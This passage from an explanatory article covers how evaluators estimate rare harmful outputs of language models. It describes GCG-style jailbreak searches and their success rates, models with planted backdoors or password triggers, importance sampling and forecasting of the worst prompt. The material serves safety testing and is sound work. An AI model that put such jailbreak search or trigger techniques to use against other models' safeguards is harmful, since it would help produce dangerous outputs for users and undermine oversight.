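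Evaluators should first test the search on a model with a planted solution, because this can expose a bug in minutes. They can train a copy of the model to misbehave on certain inputs, or use an older version with a known jailbreak. With open weights, they can also run an unrestricted search over embeddings. If even that search fails, the most likely explanation is a fault in the search, as it was with the circuit breakers defense.

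A larger budget can mean more steps, more swaps per step or a longer string. Evaluators should check whether the loss was still falling when the search stopped. They should also tune the step size and other settings for the model under test, since settings copied from another paper may not suit it.

Restarts can greatly change the result. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) introduced a version of GCG that searches more broadly, including from several starting points. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the success rate from 43.7% to 78.7%. Strings it found on that model worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct 93.2% of the time, up from 79.0%, but on Gemma-7B-It only 7.2%, up from 5.8%.

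The number of restarts limits what a failed search can show. If the search finds a harmful input from a fraction f of starting points, the chance that r independent restarts all fail is (1 − f)ʳ. After ten failures, f could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. An evaluator would need 59 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%. The limit applies only to the search and settings used.

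The random-swap baseline runs the same search without the gradient. If it clearly beats the gradient version, the gradient is probably misleading. If the two do about equally well, the gradient may still be sound, because Pandya and colleagues found almost no difference on average when both versions tested 512 swaps per step. Testing fewer swaps per step makes the comparison more sensitive. Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark of 14 methods includes gradient-free variants of GCG and a plain random search, so evaluators do not have to write their own.

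The last two checks have produced some of the largest reversals, including both improved results against circuit breakers. They are most informative when they differ a lot from the original search. A second target phrase that begins with the same words, or a random search that uses the same loss, is likely to fail for the same reason as the first attempt. No combination of these checks can rule out a cryptographically protected trigger.

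### How many clean samples limit a probability?

Once several good searches have failed, an evaluator may still want to know how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use. Suppose the evaluator draws n prompts at random from the prompts users send, gets one answer to each and finds no harmful answers. If the true probability of harm is P, the chance of this result is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

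P ≈ 3 / n

as the highest probability compatible with the result at 95% confidence. With 10,000 clean answers, P could still be 0.03%, or 300 harmful answers a day in a service that handles a million prompts. Showing that P is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean answers, along with a judge that does not miss harmful ones.

This limit does not apply to an adversary. P is an average over the prompts that ordinary users send, while an adversary can choose the single worst prompt and send it repeatedly. Suppose a two-token password makes a model comply with any request. A random pair of tokens from Gemma 2's vocabulary would match the password about once in 66 billion draws, so 3 million samples would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who knew it could trigger the behaviour every time.

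Collecting many answers to the same prompt can also reveal harm that a single answer would not. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they compared the model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random answers. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that a judge labelled harmful.

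| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these requests may be false alarms. Even if a judge wrongly flags only one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers, assuming its errors are independent.

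### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by deliberately sampling cases in which the behaviour is more common, then correcting for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability under the distribution the evaluator samples from. Then

P = E_q[p(x)/q(x) · 1(behaviour)]

where E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q, and 1(behaviour) equals 1 if the input causes the behaviour and 0 if it does not. An input that q makes 1,000 times as common as usual counts for only a thousandth as much. The formula is exact if q gives some probability to every input that could cause the behaviour.

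It can still fail in practice. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs and ten of them cause the behaviour, so P is 10⁻⁵. The evaluator's search has found only one of the ten, and q assigns that input a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine a probability of 10⁻⁸. The known input comes up in about half of the samples with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which adds about 10⁻⁶ to the estimate. The other nine would supply the rest, but 65,536 samples have only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. The evaluator will nearly always get an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low.

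Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used gradients to choose q. They estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's most likely output. They tested transformers of one, two and four layers on eight simple input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, they first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true probabilities and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

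Their first method changes the probability of each input token separately:

qᵢ(t) ∝ pᵢ(t) · exp(sᵢ(t)/T)

Here pᵢ(t) is the ordinary probability of token t at position i, and sᵢ(t) is the average slope of the target token's score when t appears there. The temperature T controls how far q departs from p. If T is 1 and one token's slope is 2 higher than another's, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's is about 7.4 times as high under q as under p. The method draws inputs from q, computes new gradients, updates q and repeats.

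The first method misses combinations of tokens that work only together. Wu and Hilton's second method therefore takes a random walk through whole inputs. It uses the gradient to propose single-token swaps, much as GCG does, and accepts or rejects them so that inputs with a high target score come up more often. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

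Both methods beat two others that do not search for inputs. The better of those two methods records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pair. From 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, some of which may produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

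Methods like this could work even where every search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as zero. But the outputs look random, so the probability of any one string is easy to estimate at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

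Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and found that the two importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Partly to deal with zeros, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which an evaluator with a real model would not have.

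Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it could split an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ into eight stages, with one in ten samples passing each stage. At every stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them and moves the copies slightly. To keep the copies close to activations that ordinary inputs produce, it uses the gradient of a distribution fitted to those ordinary activations, not the gradient of the target token's score. If the fitted distribution is inaccurate for very unusual activations, the probability estimate will be inaccurate too.

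The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. The new method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method tends to overestimate and did better when underestimates counted much more. In Wu and Hilton's main measure, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An evaluator worried about a catastrophe may prefer that measure, but it rewards caution as well as accuracy.

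All these tests concern a single output token from small models. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters, with the prompt held fixed. They steer the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the steered model, and weight each answer to correct for the steering. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead, but devotes more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the target behaviour.

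Such methods need a way to tell which partial answers are promising. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be the probability that the behaviour will eventually occur. Before the first token, this is the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate, so every practical guide is an approximation.

### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

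Another approach predicts the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour, even when it is far too low to show up in one answer. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. For a prompt with probability p, they define a score

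ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that the score of the worst prompt in n tends to rise in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. On this straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three-quarters. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

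Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mainly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Of all their forecasts of the worst prompt in this test, 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer and left out other answers with the same content.

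The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Angell and colleagues show that this assumption can easily fail, because even ordinary rewording of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An adversary who adapts each prompt to the model's replies, or runs GCG on an open copy, departs much further from the test distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test such adversaries. They describe optimisation as making different errors from forecasting, because it can find behaviour too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can miss common behaviour if it searches the wrong kind of input or stops at a local optimum.
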